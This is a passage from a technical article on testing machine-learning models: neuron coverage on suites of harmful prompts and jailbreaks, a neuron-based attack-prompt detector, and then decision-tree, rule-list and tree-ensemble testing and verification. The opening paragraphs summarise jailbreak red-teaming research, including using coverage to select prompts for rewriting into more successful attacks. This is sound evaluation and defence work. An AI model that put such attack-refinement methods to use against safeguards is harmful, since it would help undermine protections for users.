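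Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, effectively reversed the experiment, starting with harmful requests instead of ordinary questions. They used two collections of these requests and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron-based criteria by 21.56% on one collection and 43.26% on the other. On the second collection, adding successful jailbreaks raised the average by only 12.89%.

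In both studies, coverage rose most when the new prompts were least like those already in the suite. These were attack prompts when the suite contained ordinary questions, and harmless prompts when it contained harmful requests. A tester who used coverage to judge a suite of harmful requests could therefore improve the score by adding questions about recipes and homework.

Wei and colleagues propose measuring coverage only along directions related to harmful content. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record its internal state in several middle layers and find the 64 directions in which those states vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the strength of direction *j* is

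*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ)

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal state, μ is the average state for the 100 prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction. The simplest of their six criteria counts the share of directions whose strength exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt. Others divide each direction into ranges or look at combinations of directions.

With this method, harmless prompts raised the average score by only 0.76% on the first collection. Successful jailbreaks raised it by about 7.7%, but adding the same number of harmful requests without selecting for success raised it by about 5.8%. As with the misspelled texts, most of the increase came from adding new material, not from the model's failures. The method is therefore better for checking how many kinds of harmful request a suite contains than for predicting which ones will succeed. It also depends on someone choosing the 100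 prompts that define what counts as harmful.

Neuron activity is more useful for detecting individual attack prompts. Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small separate network to recognise attacks from these counts, using 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 attacks. The network averaged 93.61% accuracy across three models and several sets of prompts, including some types of attack absent from its training data. Filters that flag improbable text did well on ordinary prompts but missed nearly all attacks written fluently.

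This detector learns from labelled examples and examines each prompt separately. It does not use a coverage score, which describes a whole suite. The detector's success shows that internal activity contains information about the type of prompt, but not that a suite with higher coverage is better.

False alarms would also matter in practice. On Llama 2, the detector caught 97% of one set of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were attacks, it would catch 97 of them but flag about 436 ordinary prompts, so fewer than one in five alarms would be real.

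Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to select prompts for further rewriting. In a small trial on one model, this produced more successful attacks than random selection, which agrees with the modest gains that Ren and colleagues found.

### Whether code coverage does any better

A defender of neuron coverage could object that ordinary code coverage does not meet the standard these experiments set either. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found a lack of correlation between code coverage and defect detection. If testers use code coverage despite such results, a weak correlation may not be reason enough to reject neuron coverage.

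The objection is fair when someone uses either score to predict how many faults a suite will find. But code coverage is useful even if it doesn't correlate with the number of faults found, because a coverage report lists the lines that the suite never runs, and the suite can't reveal a mistake in those lines.

Neuron coverage can give a similar guarantee in one case. When a ReLU neuron is off, its outgoing weights have no effect, so a suite that never turns it on cannot reveal an error in them, such as the wrong *v* in the example network. However, this stops being useful once a suite covers every neuron, and ordinary suites soon do. The original texts in Ren and colleagues' study already covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25. Raising the threshold or dividing each neuron's range into sections makes the score more demanding but removes the guarantee, because a weight can affect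 the answer whenever its neuron's output is above zero.

Ordinary software also has an alternative to coverage with better evidence behind it, mutation score, which is the share of planted faults that a test suite detects. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* describes a 2014 study that found mutation score was significantly correlated with the detection of real faults in several Java projects. It also describes later work at Google, which found that tests written to detect planted faults also caught real bugs in production systems, and a 2022 study that confirmed the link on a larger collection of projects.

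A similar comparison for neural networks would count the real faults each suite finds, using suites of equal size. Kim and colleagues also suggest building a series of suites, each containing all the tests in the one before, and checking how strongly a criterion responds as the suites get better at finding faults. They say the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for such experiments, and regard planted faults as the best substitute until one exists.

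## Testing a decision tree by its paths and thresholds

Path testing suits a decision tree better than a neural network. A tree sends each input down one path of threshold questions and gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf. Suppose a developer trains a tree for the same approval task as the example network. The inputs *x* and *y* again lie between 0 and 1, and the network's formula with *v* = 1 is still the right rule, so the tester can use it as the oracle. Training produces this tree:

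```
          x > 0.65?
          /       \
        yes        no
         |          |
      approve    y > 0.8?
                 /      \
               yes       no
                |         |
             approve    reject
```

### Three paths, three tests

To find a test for a path, the tester starts with the full range of each feature (input variable) and narrows these ranges question by question along the path. Any input within the remaining ranges follows that path.

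| Path | Range of *x* | Range of *y* | Answer | Features used | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* > 0.65 | above 0.65 | any | approve | *x* | (0.9, 0.5) |
| *x* ≤ 0.65, *y* > 0.8 | up to 0.65 | above 0.8 | approve | *x* and *y* | (0.6, 0.9) |
| *x* ≤ 0.65, *y* ≤ 0.8 | up to 0.65 | up to 0.8 | reject | *x* and *y* | (0.4, 0.3) |

These tests reach all three leaves, so leaf coverage is 100%, and the tree gives the right answer for each one. They would also satisfy MC/DC if a programmer wrote the tree as the single decision "*x* > 0.65 or *y* > 0.8". But the tree is wrong for about 15% of all possible inputs.

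| Leaf | Share of all inputs | Wrong answers within the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| *x* > 0.65 | 35% | none |
| *x* ≤ 0.65, *y* > 0.8 | 13% | 61.5% |
| *x* ≤ 0.65, *y* ≤ 0.8 | 52% | 13.9% |

In the 13% leaf, the correct rule approves an input only when *x* + *y* exceeds 1.3. The tree wrongly approves a strip of inputs 0.2 high that narrows from 0.5 wide at the bottom to 0.3 at the top, an area of 0.08. In the rejecting leaf, the wrong answers fill two triangles. One, where *x* − *y* exceeds 0.3, has an area of 0.35²/2, or about 0.061. The other, where *x* + *y* exceeds 1.3, has an area of 0.15²/2, or about 0.011.

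A tester who picked one random input from each leaf would find an error with probability 67%, compared with 39% for three random inputs from the whole square. Leaves are also much easier to read than activation patterns, but grouping inputs by leaf explains only about 28% of the variance in whether answers are right, the same as grouping the example network's inputs by path.

### Testing either side of a threshold

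The tester next adds one test just below each threshold and one just above it, keeping the other feature fixed. Relational-expression testing requires the same pair and a third test exactly on the threshold.

| Input | Tree's answer | Right score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, 0.3) | reject | 0.34 | approve |
| (0.66, 0.3) | approve | 0.36 | approve |
| (0.4, 0.79) | reject | 0.19 | reject |
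| (0.4, 0.81) | approve | 0.21 | reject |

The first and last tests expose errors. Each pair checks whether the right answer changes where the tree's answer does, and in both pairs the right answer stays the same.

The result depends on the value of the fixed feature. With *y* fixed at 0.5, the correct scores on either side of the first threshold are 0.28 and 0.32, so both tests pass. A test at *x* = 0.64 exposes an error if *y* is below 0.34 or between 0.66 and 0.8, which is 60% of the *y* values that lead to the rejecting leaf. The threshold of 0.8 is wrong almost everywhere, and a pair of tests 0.01 on either side of it passes only when *x* is between about 0.49 and 0.51.

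Moving the thresholds would not fully correct this tree. Parts of the right border are slanted, and each question uses only one feature, so the tree can only approximate a slanted line with steps. The developer would have to add more questions, each of which would add a leaf to test.

### Why paths are manageable in a tree

A program with 25 consecutive if-statements can have 33.5 million paths, but a decision tree with 25 yes-or-no questions has only 26. Paths in a tree never rejoin, so each leaf has exactly one path, and there is one more leaf than there are questions. The number of leaves equals McCabe's complexity number, so basis path testing of a tree is the same as full path testing. Tests that reach every leaf also take every branch and exercise every def-use pair between a feature and the questions that use it.

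It is just as easy to check whether any input can follow a path. A path that requires *x* to be at most 0.65 and later above 0.8 is infeasible, because the two ranges do not overlap. A newly trained tree normally has no infeasible paths, because the learning procedure divides the training examples among the leaves and each leaf receives at least one. Such paths can appear if someone edits the tree by hand. Some combinations of feature values may also satisfy every condition on a path but never occur, such as an eight-year-old rider with a pensioner's pass.

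The tree also shows which features affect each answer. When *x* is above 0.65, the tree never reads *y*, so no change to *y* can alter the approval. A reviewer can look for paths that omit a feature they should use, or use one they should omit. This check can miss indirect effects, since a postcode can stand in for income even if the tree never reads income.

Finally, a person can check a whole leaf without running a test. The path to the 13% leaf is a rule that approves anyone with *y* above 0.8, even if *x* is zero. Someone who knows the task could reject that rule at once, even though the test (0.6, 0.9) passes.

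### Thresholds that come from data

In the fare function, the number 12 comes from the operator's rule, while each threshold in a trained tree comes from the training examples. If the nearest examples on either side of a threshold had *x* values of 0.62 and 0.68, a procedure that splits halfway between them would choose 0.65, although any threshold in that gap would fit the examples equally well. A boundary test at 0.64 would fall in the same gap, where the developer has no data.

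This makes boundary tests valuable when there is an oracle. Suppose the file of old bus tickets has child fares for 8-year-olds and adult fares for 12-year-olds, but no tickets for ages 9 to 11. The learned threshold could be 10, and the tree would charge an 11-year-old the adult fare. Held-out tickets from the same file would probably not reveal the mistake, because they have the same gap. A tester can find it by trying ages 10 and 11 and comparing the tree's answers with the published fares.

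Without such a rule, testers can use the tree to choose inputs but not to determine the correct outputs. Like code coverage, leaf coverage also misses errors of omission, such as a fare rule that is missing from the tree because no past ticket reflected it.

Not every leaf corresponds to a rule that someone would recognise. In *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures*, Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2025) trained a tree with 104 leaves on records of 306 breast cancer patients, or about three patients per leaf. Many of those leaves probably reflect chance differences between patients. Covering all of them would take a third of the dataset, and a leaf that a test suite misses may not represent any real group of patients.

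### One loop for every tree

An ordinary coverage tool may not see the tree's branches at all. Libraries often store a tree as a set of arrays, which list each node's feature, threshold and children, and use one loop to follow an input through them:

```
node = 0
while node is not a leaf:
    if input[feature[node]] <= threshold[node]:
        node = left[node]
    else:
        node = right[node]
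return answer[node]
```

This code has two decisions, however large the tree is. In the example tree, the input (0.6, 0.9) goes left at the first node and right at the second, so this one input achieves full statement and branch coverage while reaching only one of the three leaves. The coverage report would be the same if all the thresholds were wrong, as with the inference code of a neural network.

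The tester therefore has to measure coverage on the tree itself. Silveira and colleagues used scikit-learn, a popular Python library that gives access to these arrays. They wrote a short recursive function that starts at the root, follows both children of every node and saves the path whenever it reaches a leaf. Alternatively, the tester can convert the tree into nested if-statements so that an ordinary coverage tool can count the branches.

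### Results on 16 datasets

Santos, Silveira and colleagues (2021), in *On Using Decision Tree Coverage Criteria for Testing Machine Learning Models*, proposed leaf coverage, which they called decision tree coverage, and boundary tests for trees. They tried both on 12 datasets. The 2025 study extended this to 16 datasets and added mutation testing. Its smallest tree, trained on Iris (measurements of 150 flowers from three species), had 17 nodes, nine of them leaves. The largest had 2,161 nodes, and the median tree had 49 nodes and 25 leaves.

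For each tree, Silveira and colleagues built one test suite by picking a random record from every leaf, and a second by creating an artificial input near the thresholds on each path. They ran both suites on a *k*-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) model rather than on the tree. A k-NN model stores the training examples and gives a new input the most common class among the *k* examples closest to it.

They compared the results with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The table shows the k-NN model's accuracy on each kind of test.

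| Tests | Median of 16 datasets | Iris | Banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| One record per leaf | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Boundary inputs | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Records that kill mutants | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Silveira and colleagues considered a lower score better, because a test suite that makes a model fail more often reveals more of its faults. The boundary inputs ranked best by this measure.

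The leaf-covering result occurs because a tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class puts unusual examples in small leaves of their own. Choosing one record per leaf gives each small leaf the same weight as a leaf with 50 ordinary flowers. A k-NN model tends to misclassify the unusual examples because most of their neighbours belong to another class.

This is still a useful way to find errors. On Iris, the k-NN model misclassified three of the nine leaf-covering flowers, whereas it would misclassify about 0.3 of nine random flowers on average. These were real flowers with recorded species, so the tester had an oracle. The suite's accuracy of 0.67 does not estimate the model's accuracy in use, because the suite over-represents unusual flowers.

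Some of the suites also did not cover every leaf. The study lists six leaf-covering tests for the penguin dataset, whose tree had 16 leaves, and seven for the hawk dataset, whose tree had 14.

The study provides little evidence about testing the tree itself. The tree was trained on the whole dataset, including every record in the leaf-covering suite, so it would get nearly all of them right. A more relevant experiment would give the tree new labelled examples and check whether choosing one per leaf reveals more errors than choosing the same number at random.

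### Labels for artificial inputs

The boundary results are harder to interpret because nobody observed the correct classes for the inputs. In an example from the Iris dataset in Silveira's master's thesis on the same work, one leaf contains flowers with petals wider than 1.75 cm, and its boundary input has a petal width of 1.925 cm, 10% above the threshold. The thesis lists this input with the leaf's class, although no botanist classified a flower with those measurements.

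If all the boundary labels came from leaves in this way, the k-NN model's score measures how often it agrees with the tree, and either could be wrong when they disagree. The k-NN model recognised essentially all the real banknotes, including those in the leaf-covering suite, but only 48% of the boundary inputs. This suggests that the artificial inputs or their labels account for much of the low score.

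Counting a lower score as better makes this more serious, because it rewards bad labels. On a problem with two equally common classes, random labels would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so they would appear more effective than most of the leaf-covering suites. A suite with every label wrong could appear best. Eleven of the 16 datasets have two classes, so the median of 0.52 for boundary inputs is close to what random labels might produce. On one cancer dataset, however, the model scored higher on boundary inputs (0.97) than in cross-validation (0.88).

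The 10% margin can be too wide to catch errors near a threshold. In the example tree, 10% below the threshold of 0.65 is 0.585. The test (0.585, 0.3) passes, so it misses the error that (0.64, 0.3) reveals. The size of the margin also depends on the units. For a temperature threshold of 20 °C, the margin is 2 degrees, but for the same threshold in kelvins, about 293, it is about 29. For a threshold of zero, the margin is zero.

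A fixed margin can even put an input in the wrong leaf. In *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models*, Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues show an Iris tree with a leaf for petal widths above 1.65 cm and up to 1.75 cm. Adding 10% to the lower threshold gives 1.815 cm, and subtracting 10% from the upper one gives 1.575 cm. Neither value reaches that leaf, so the leaf's class would be the wrong label for both, even according to the tree.

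Durelli and colleagues avoid this by intersecting the ranges along each path before generating inputs. The path to one versicolor leaf, for example, requires a petal length of at most 4.95 cm and a width between 0.80 and 1.65 cm. If a path sets only one limit on a feature, their tool takes the other from the training data. For features the path doesn't use, it picks among three values found in flowers of the leaf's class. It generates 100 random inputs for each leaf and checks whether another model predicts the leaf's class. For boundary tests, it narrows the ranges towards one end, for example to petal lengths between 4.16 and 4.95 cm.

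Even inputs that reach the right leaf can be unrealistic. The tool set the minimum petal length for this versicolor leaf at 1.00 cm, but the shortest versicolor petal in the Iris data is 3.0 cm, and only setosa flowers have petals as short as 1 cm. About half of the resulting range is therefore below the length of any versicolor petal in the data, but the tool sets "versicolor" as the other model's expected output for the whole range.

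On 21 datasets, a k-NN model with *k* = 5 scored significantly lower on these generated inputs than in cross-validation. This shows that the two models disagree on inputs unlike the training data. A tester could still use the disagreements to choose which inputs to show an expert, who might find a fault in either model or decide that an input is impossible.

Real records near the thresholds already have labels, so using them would avoid most of these problems. Silveira mentions follow-up work that selects the closest existing values instead of creating new ones. These tests might lie farther from a threshold, particularly where the data are sparse.

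### Mutants that survive on the threshold

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect a change to the tree. Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Test Data Selection Based on Applying Mutation Testing to Decision Tree Models*, and the 2025 study applied it to all 16 datasets. The program makes copies of the tree, each with one small change. Some changes replace the comparison in a question, such as ≤, with <, >, ≥ or ==. Others replace a threshold with another that the tree uses for the same feature.

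Mutating the eight questions in the Iris tree gave 32 changed comparisons and 10 changed thresholds. Ten flowers killed 34 of these 42 mutants, for a mutation score of 80.95%. The median score over the 16 datasets was 79.42%.

Most of the surviving mutants had the same change, from "at most" to "below". Silveira and colleagues report that mutants of this kind survived in every tree. The 16 trees had one such mutant for each of their 2,271 questions, so these mutants made up about 94% of the 2,425 survivors. Without them, the suites killed 98.5% of the remaining mutants. The scores near 80% are therefore a poor measure of differences in quality between the suites.

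Silveira and colleagues considered these mutants equivalent to the original tree because thresholds fall between the values in the data, so no record lies exactly on one. This is true of the records they searched, but other inputs might lie on a threshold. For example, iris petal widths are recorded to the nearest millimetre, so none is exactly at the 1.75 cm threshold. If someone measured a new flower more finely and got 1.75 cm, the original tree would send it left and the mutant would send it right.

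Whether such a mutant is really equivalent depends on which inputs are possible. If ages are in whole years and the threshold is 11.5, no rider's age can equal the threshold. But the incomplete ticket file gives a threshold of 10, so a ten-year-old's age equals it, and that rider could pay a different fare under the mutant. An input on the threshold kills the mutant only if the two branches lead to different answers for that input.

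The example tree has no threshold mutants because it uses each feature only once. It has eight mutants with changed comparisons, and the three leaf-covering tests kill six of them. The two survivors treat *x* = 0.65 or *y* = 0.8 as above the threshold. The tests (0.65, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8) kill them, which raises the mutation score to 100%.

The original tree gives the right answer for all five tests, so a suite can reach every leaf and kill all these mutants while missing errors that affect 15% of inputs. A test kills a mutant when the mutant's output differs from the original tree's, which does not show that the original thresholds are right. The mutants also leave out small shifts, such as moving 0.65 to 0.6, which would require the tester to try inputs closer to the threshold.

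### Comparing a learned tree with a reference tree

If the correct rule is also available as a decision tree, a program can compare the two trees without a test suite. In *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees*, Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues (2020) generated random reference trees, used each to label training examples, and checked how closely the learned trees matched the reference.

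Their program follows both trees at once and lists every pair of paths that some input could take together. The degree of equivalence is the share of these pairs that end in the same answer:

degree of equivalence = overlapping pairs with the same answer / all overlapping pairs

In their worked example, the two trees agree on five of eight overlapping pairs, so the degree of equivalence is 0.625. It is 1 only if the trees agree on every input.

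This measure gives rare cases the same weight as common ones. Suppose a learned tree has the same six leaves as the tree for the fare rule but gives the wrong price for students in zone 3. The two trees agree on five of the six pairs, so the fault lowers the degree of equivalence to 83%. If such students are rare, the learned tree's held-out accuracy could still be 99.8%, because accuracy estimates how often riders pay the right fare.

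Xiao and colleagues used reference trees with ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 different inputs. When every path had five questions, ID3, a learning procedure from 1986, needed about 1,200 random examples to reach an average degree of equivalence of 90%. Because random examples repeat, 1,200 of them contain only about 69% of the possible inputs. With eight questions per path, ID3 needed about 1,800 examples. J48 and simpleCART, versions of two other standard procedures, needed about 1,800 examples with five questions per path and about 3,000 with eight.

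InferDT, which searches for the best tree that fits the examples, exceeded 99% with relatively few examples, but its computing time grew exponentially with tree depth. These comparisons used error-free examples and no pruning, the step that removes branches likely to reflect noise. Xiao and colleagues expect J48 and simpleCART to do better on noisy data, where pruning should help.

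## Testing forests, rule lists and systems that mix networks with rules

One test per leaf covers a decision tree because each input follows exactly one path, and that path alone determines the answer. Many other learned models also contain readable conditions, but their rules can block or contradict each other, and their trees can combine their outputs. Testers therefore learn less about these models' answers from a coverage score.

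### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-else statements in which the first rule that matches an input gives the answer. This list gives the same answers as the decision tree for the approval task:

```
1  if x > 0.65:                    approve
2  else if x <= 0.7 and y > 0.8:   approve
3  else if y > 0.9:                reject
4  else:                           reject
```

The order of the rules acts as control flow, since an input reaches a rule only if it matches none of the earlier ones. Rule 3 is dead code because, among inputs with *y* above 0.9, rule 1 catches those with *x* above 0.65 and rule 2 catches the rest. Neither rule alone would block rule 3, so a reviewer who compares rules two at a time would miss the problem. The tests (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.3) trigger rules 1, 2 and 4. This gives 75% rule coverage, which is the maximum because no input can reach rule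 3.

Moving rule 3 to the top would change the answer for the 10% of inputs with *y* above 0.9. The three tests would still give the same answers, and coverage would still be 75%. But the uncovered rule could now fire, so the tester would need a fourth test.

To distinguish these cases, a program can search for an input that matches a rule and none of the earlier ones. If no such input exists, the developer can delete the rule. A similar search finds dead conditions. For example, *x* is at most 0.65 by the time execution reaches rule 2, so no test can make `x <= 0.7` false and MC/DC is impossible for that condition.

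### Rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no order. Several can match the same input, and a vote or another tie-breaking step then picks the answer. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to look for faults in rule sets learned by two programs, Orange and Boomer. They call a rule redundant if other rules with the same answer already match all its inputs. Such a rule can still fire, so a coverage report would not show that it is redundant.

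After removing duplicates and rules that could never fire, they found redundant rules in 16 of 127 Orange sets and 42 of 180 Boomer sets, although the analysis timed out on 12 Orange sets and 16 Boomer sets.

Conflicts were much more common. On average, 50% of pairs of rules with different answers in Orange, and 99% in Boomer, could match the same input. Boomer creates these overlaps deliberately because it combines many rules to make accurate predictions. A test suite can trigger every rule without testing most of the conflicts. An average Orange set had 175 rules and two possible answers. If the rules were split evenly between the answers and half of the opposing pairs conflicted, there would be about 3,800 conflicts to test.

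Siala and colleagues also treated each path of a decision tree as a rule. In 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, at least one path contained a condition that made no difference, because reversing it led to another leaf with the same answer. The analysis timed out on the other 21. On average, a third of the conditions in the 175 trees were redundant. No pair of tests can show that such a condition affects the answer on its path, so many MC/DC requirements would go unmet even in a tree that is easy to read.

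### Expert systems

Rule coverage is older than most of these learning programs. Testers developed it for expert systems, which chain rules to reach a conclusion such as a medical diagnosis. *Designing a Testing Strategy for Expert Systems* (1988) describes the knowledge base as a huge program without modules. *Tool for Structural Testing of Rule-based System* notes that traditional methods can test the inference engine, the general program that applies the rules, but that the rules need their own method. Traditional methods can likewise test a neural network's inference code but not its weights, which, unlike rules, a person cannot read.

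Barr (1997), in *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, drew the rules as a graph running from findings, such as symptoms, through intermediate conclusions to final ones. Barr's tool, TRUBAC, records which parts of the graph the tests use and offers five measures of coverage:

| Measure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|
| Each class | a chain of rules to every final conclusion |
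| Each hypothesis | a chain to every intermediate and final conclusion |
| Each class, every sub-class | a chain for every connected pair of an intermediate and a final conclusion |
| Each class, every finding | a chain for every connected pair of a finding and a final conclusion |
| All edges | every link in the graph |

The measures that pair a conclusion with what leads to it resemble def-use coverage, and Barr cites earlier data-flow testing as a basis for the work. Even all-edges coverage does not require testing every combination of rules.

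If no test covers a rule, either the tests are incomplete or the rule is unnecessary. Barr considers the second explanation more likely if the tests represent real use and the system answers them correctly. Deleting the rule could still be a mistake if it concerns a rare disease that no patient in the sample had.

The graph also shows what to retest after a change. In a prototype for diagnosing rheumatic diseases, 57% of the intermediate conclusions that led to rheumatoid arthritis also led to mixed connective tissue disease. A developer who edits the rules for arthritis should therefore rerun the tests for both diseases. A developer who retrains a neural network has no comparable guide, because retraining can change any of its weights.

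### Trees with formulas in their leaves

Some trees store a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed answer. Suppose the correct child fare is 2 + 0.25 × distance in kilometres, but the leaf for children contains 1.5 + 0.3 × distance. A test at 10 km reaches the leaf and passes because both formulas give 4.50, but at 2 km the learned fare is 2.10 instead of 2.50.

Leaf coverage checks only that the tests reach each leaf's formula. Checking the formula itself takes *d* + 1 suitably spread tests for *d* inputs, as in an activation region of a ReLU network, provided that the correct output is also linear there and the tester knows its value for each test. A tree with 10 leaves and five inputs would need 60 tests, far fewer than the regions of most networks would require.

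### Forests and boosted trees

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are both called tree ensembles. A random forest trains each of its many trees on a random part of the data, then averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

Each input to a forest reaches one leaf in every tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, full leaf coverage means reaching 3,200 leaves, which could take as few as 32 tests. But the forest's answer depends on the combination of leaves, and there are 32¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

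A forest of three trees, each with a single condition, shows what leaf coverage misses. For the approval task, tree A approves if *x* > 0.65, tree B if *y* > 0.8, and tree C if *x* > 0.4. The forest's decision is the majority vote of the three trees.

| Range of *x* | Range of *y* | Trees that approve | Forest's answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | up to 0.8 | none | reject | (0.1, 0.5) |
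| up to 0.4 | above 0.8 | B | reject | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 0.4 to 0.65 | up to 0.8 | C | reject | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 to 0.65 | above 0.8 | B and C | approve | (0.5, 0.9) |
| above 0.65 | up to 0.8 | A and C | approve | (0.9, 0.5) |
| above 0.65 | above 0.8 | all | approve | (0.9, 0.9) |

The tests in the top and bottom rows reach all six leaves. The trees agree on both inputs, so full leaf coverage does not require testing a split vote. All six tests pass, although the forest gives the wrong answer for about 8% of inputs.

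The table has six rows instead of eight because tree A cannot approve an input that tree C rejects. More generally, the thresholds for each feature divide the inputs into boxes, called cells, and every input in a cell reaches the same leaves. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give the number of cells for features with *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₚ distinct thresholds:

cells = (*m*₁ + 1) × (*m*₂ + 1) × … × (*m*ₚ + 1)

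If the 100 trees use three features, with 40 distinct thresholds per feature, there are 41³ = 68,921 cells, so at most that many combinations of leaves are feasible. A computer could easily run one test per cell, but labelling all the tests would take a lot of work without a rule to supply the right answers. With ten such features, there would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cells.

### Checking cells without running tests

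A verification tool can check a requirement on whole groups of cells. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) introduced one called VoTE. It starts with the box of inputs that reach one leaf of the first tree, narrows it to those that also reach a particular leaf of the second tree, and continues through all the trees. If a box becomes empty, the tool drops that combination of leaves and every longer one that contains it. Each surviving box has a single output, which the tool checks against the requirement.

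This works best when the trees use the same few features, because many combinations then contradict each other. On a collision-detection task with six inputs, VoTE checked forests of 25 trees. On digit images with 784 pixels, where the trees had few features in common, it could list all the combinations for only four trees.

A method that needs less computation adds up the smallest leaf value in each tree to get a lower limit on the output, and the largest values to get an upper limit. No input can give a result outside this range, but the range may be too wide to settle the question, since one input might not reach all the extreme leaves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, describe a later version of VoTE that combines the two methods. It first calculates limits for a large box. If these are inconclusive, it splits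 the box along the leaves of one tree and tries again.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on boosted trees that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One of ten requirements was that if the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the system had to repeat that advice or report no conflict. They removed every training example that violated a requirement, and the trained models were over 95% accurate, but VoTE still found violations of four requirements. Held-out tests drawn from the same filtered data would be unlikely to reveal such violations.

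Other tools search for a suspicious pattern instead of checking a stated requirement. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as an abrupt change in output that reverses within a small range of one input. For example, an admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Their tool, Vikriti, found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again within a tiny range of one cell measurement, which three oncologists confirmed was an anomaly. Glitches give a tester who has no oracle a few inputs worth showing to an expert.

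Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the cells in which changing a protected feature, such as age or gender, can shift the output by more than a set amount. In their two-tree example, two of the nine cells are sensitive in this way. Their tool, XCount, estimates the number for larger ensembles. They suggest that a regulator could require the sensitive part of the input space to stay below 1%. But the count gives a narrow, empty cell the same weight as one containing half the customers, so it does not measure how many people the sensitivity affects.

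| Task | Inputs | Size of the ensemble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all combinations (VoTE, 2019) | 784 | 5 trees, depth 10 | stopped unfinished after 72 hours |
| Check small changes to test inputs (VoTE, 2019) | 6 | 25 trees, depth 20 | 42 minutes, or 15 hours for a forest trained on noisy data |
| Check small changes to images (VoTE, 2021) | 784 | 150 boosted trees, depth 10 | 68 images unsolved at 60 seconds each |
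| Find a glitch (Vikriti) | hundreds | up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 | most cases solved within about 1.5 hours |
| Count sensitive cells (XCount) | varied | 10 to 100 trees, depth 3 to 6 | 1,552 of 3,194 cases solved within 30 minutes |

Searching for one example is usually easier than listing or counting them all, which helps explain why Vikriti can handle larger ensembles. But Chandra and colleagues proved that detecting glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth 4, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the fastest models to verify were also less robust. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) says the main limit of VoTE's original approach is that the number of combinations grows exponentially.

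### Programs that get their facts from a network

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network supplies facts, and a set of logical rules or an ordinary program uses them to reach a decision. For example, a ticket gate might use a network to estimate from a camera image whether a rider is under 12, then pass the result to a fare function. A tester can replace the network with fixed answers and cover every path, def-use pair and condition in the function. These tests show that the function charges the right fare when the network's answer is correct. If the network misclassifies a 14-year-old as under 12, the function will undercharge the rider even though its code is correct.

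Some paths that are impossible in an ordinary program are feasible in a system that mixes networks with rules. For example, one network could classify a rider as under 12 while another classifies the same rider as a pensioner, a combination the programmer may have assumed would never occur. The tester should deliberately supply such contradictions, as well as the missing outputs that a broken camera would cause.

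If the program treats a rider as a child when the network's score exceeds 0.5, tests at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 can confirm that the programmer wrote the comparison correctly, but not that 0.5 is a sensible threshold. That depends on how often the network is right at each score and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A correct final answer does not prove that the facts were true either. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the total is still 8. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, so the tester needs labels for the individual digits as well as the total. Errors can also accumulate. If a decision needs three facts, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

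### Programs written by a model

If a language model writes the fare function, the result is an ordinary program, so all the structural methods apply. The tester can draw its flow graph, trace the price from definition to use and check each condition. The program stays the same until someone edits or regenerates it, even if the developer replaces the model that wrote it.

The tests need correct answers from an independent source. If the model treats "under 12" as including 12-year-olds, it may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests, which would then pass with full coverage.

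Code with if-statements does not always contain meaningful branches. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a trained network into an equivalent if-then-else program. The program's conditions compare weighted sums of the inputs, with numbers taken from the network. An ordinary coverage tool can count these branches, but they correspond to neurons switching on or off, so covering them is no more informative than covering the network's ReLU graph.

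### Replacing a network with a tree

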